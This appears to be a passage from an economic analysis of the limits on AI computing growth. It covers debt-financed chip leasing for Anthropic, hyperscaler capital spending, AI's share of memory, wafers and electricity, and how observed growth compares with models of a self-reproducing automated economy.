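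A younger company can obtain hardware without having the cash to buy it, as Anthropic has done. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. Broadcom, which helps supply the chips, promises to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of this protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected part, which is also repaid last, pays 8.5%. Another $15.2 billion of loans, with conditional support from Google, pays for five data centres.

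Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the next limit on computing growth. That seems right for the near term, since investors arranged much of this financing in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. But the loans fund wafers, transformers and builders today and depend on revenue that Anthropic has yet to earn. Suppliers that profit from the sales guarantee the loans, so a disappointing year for AI would hurt the borrower and its guarantors at the same time.

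The build-out's share of capital spending is also limited. S&P Global (2026) reports that five hyperscalers accounted for 13% of capital spending by S&P 500 companies in 2020 and 30% in 2025, and that analysts expect 52% by 2028. The share could not double again after that, because it would exceed 100%. According to Vanguard, analysts expect hyperscaler spending to level off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. If it did, and the computing power bought per dollar kept growing 1.36-fold a year, as it did between 2023 and 2025, yearly additions of computing power would also grow 1.36-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. These forecasts are not very reliable, though, since the consensus for 2026 alone rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

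Comparatively little of the money goes into building more chip factories. TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026 (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*), about 8% of what the hyperscalers spend. Memory and equipment makers also invest, so the full share is higher. Still, an economy growing by copying its own capital would devote much more of its spending to the factories that make machines. In Binder's calculation, machinery rises from about 1% of output to 17%.

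### How much is left to absorb

If AI uses a share *s* of some input and the total supply stays fixed, its use can grow by at most a factor of 1/*s*. The table applies this limit to the inputs above. The rows use different years and denominators, so they show only roughly where AI will first run out of supply to take from other users.

| Input | Share going to AI | Most that AI's use could grow without new supply |
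|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, 2025 | Over 90% | Less than 1.1-fold |
| TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers, 2027 (projected) | 86% | 1.2-fold |
| S&P 500 capital spending, 2028 (expected, five hyperscalers) | 52% | 1.9-fold |
| Memory capacity, late 2026 (including long-term contracts) | About 50% | 2-fold |
| All 3- to 5-nanometre wafers, 2025 | 12% | 8-fold |
| World electricity, 2025 (all data centres) | 1.5% | 65-fold |

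An AI server needs all of these inputs, so the large reserve of electricity cannot make up for a shortage of memory. Companies can ease the limits by redesigning chips to use less of the scarcest input, or by taking over capacity that serves other products, as memory makers did when they converted ordinary DRAM lines to high-bandwidth memory. Growth is therefore more likely to slow in stages than to stop suddenly.

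### Comparing past growth with a closed economy

AI computing power grows between 2.5-fold and 3.3-fold a year, a continuous rate of about 0.9 to 1.2 per year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives rates of about 0.6 to 0.95 for a closed, fully automated economy with today's production methods, build lags and no consumption. Its later range of 1 to 2 per year, which allows for better methods, overlaps the observed rates. This overlap does not show that the AI sector could grow as fast on its own, because its build-out draws on other industries.

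But the two sets of figures measure different things. Between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025, the computing power of the AI chips that Nvidia sold and Google bought grew at a rate of 1.04 per year. Of this, 0.34 came from more computing power per processor die, which the closed-economy model leaves out. The other 0.70 came from growth in the number of dies, which is within the modelled range. If capacity for advanced chips grew by 14% a year, as SEMI expects, that would account for only 0.13 of the 0.70. Most of the remaining 0.57 would have come from AI chips taking a larger share of existing capacity. This split is rough, because the 14% is a forecast for a wider group of processes and capacity for the newest ones probably grew faster. Under any plausible figure, though, the shift of existing capacity to AI chips would still account for a large part of the total.

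Even the 0.13 is not self-reproduction, since the new fabs relied on human workers and materials from other industries. The sector's past growth mostly reflects how much outsiders were willing to supply, so it is very weak evidence of how fast the sector could grow without them.

For the same reason, a slowdown in sales of AI computing power would not necessarily mean that fab capacity was growing more slowly. If AI's share of advanced wafers stopped rising while capacity grew by 14% a year and each die still became 1.4 times as powerful each year, sales would grow about 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. The slowdown would come from the end of absorption, as in the fourth year of the example at the start, and capacity growth might even be speeding up.

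Labour shortages and cautious investors could also keep capacity growing slowly, but neither would limit growth in the automated economy that Binder models. Even in that economy, energy output takes about four years to double for the first time, so several years of slow growth would be consistent with rapid growth later.

A slowdown would be evidence against rapid self-reproduction if output of the machines grew by only 10% or 20% a year even though machines already did nearly all the work in fabs, mines and equipment factories and their owners reinvested heavily. If ASML and its suppliers doubled their output every year while employing fewer people and buying a smaller share of their inputs from other industries, that would be much better evidence for self-reproduction than any increase in AI computing power so far.
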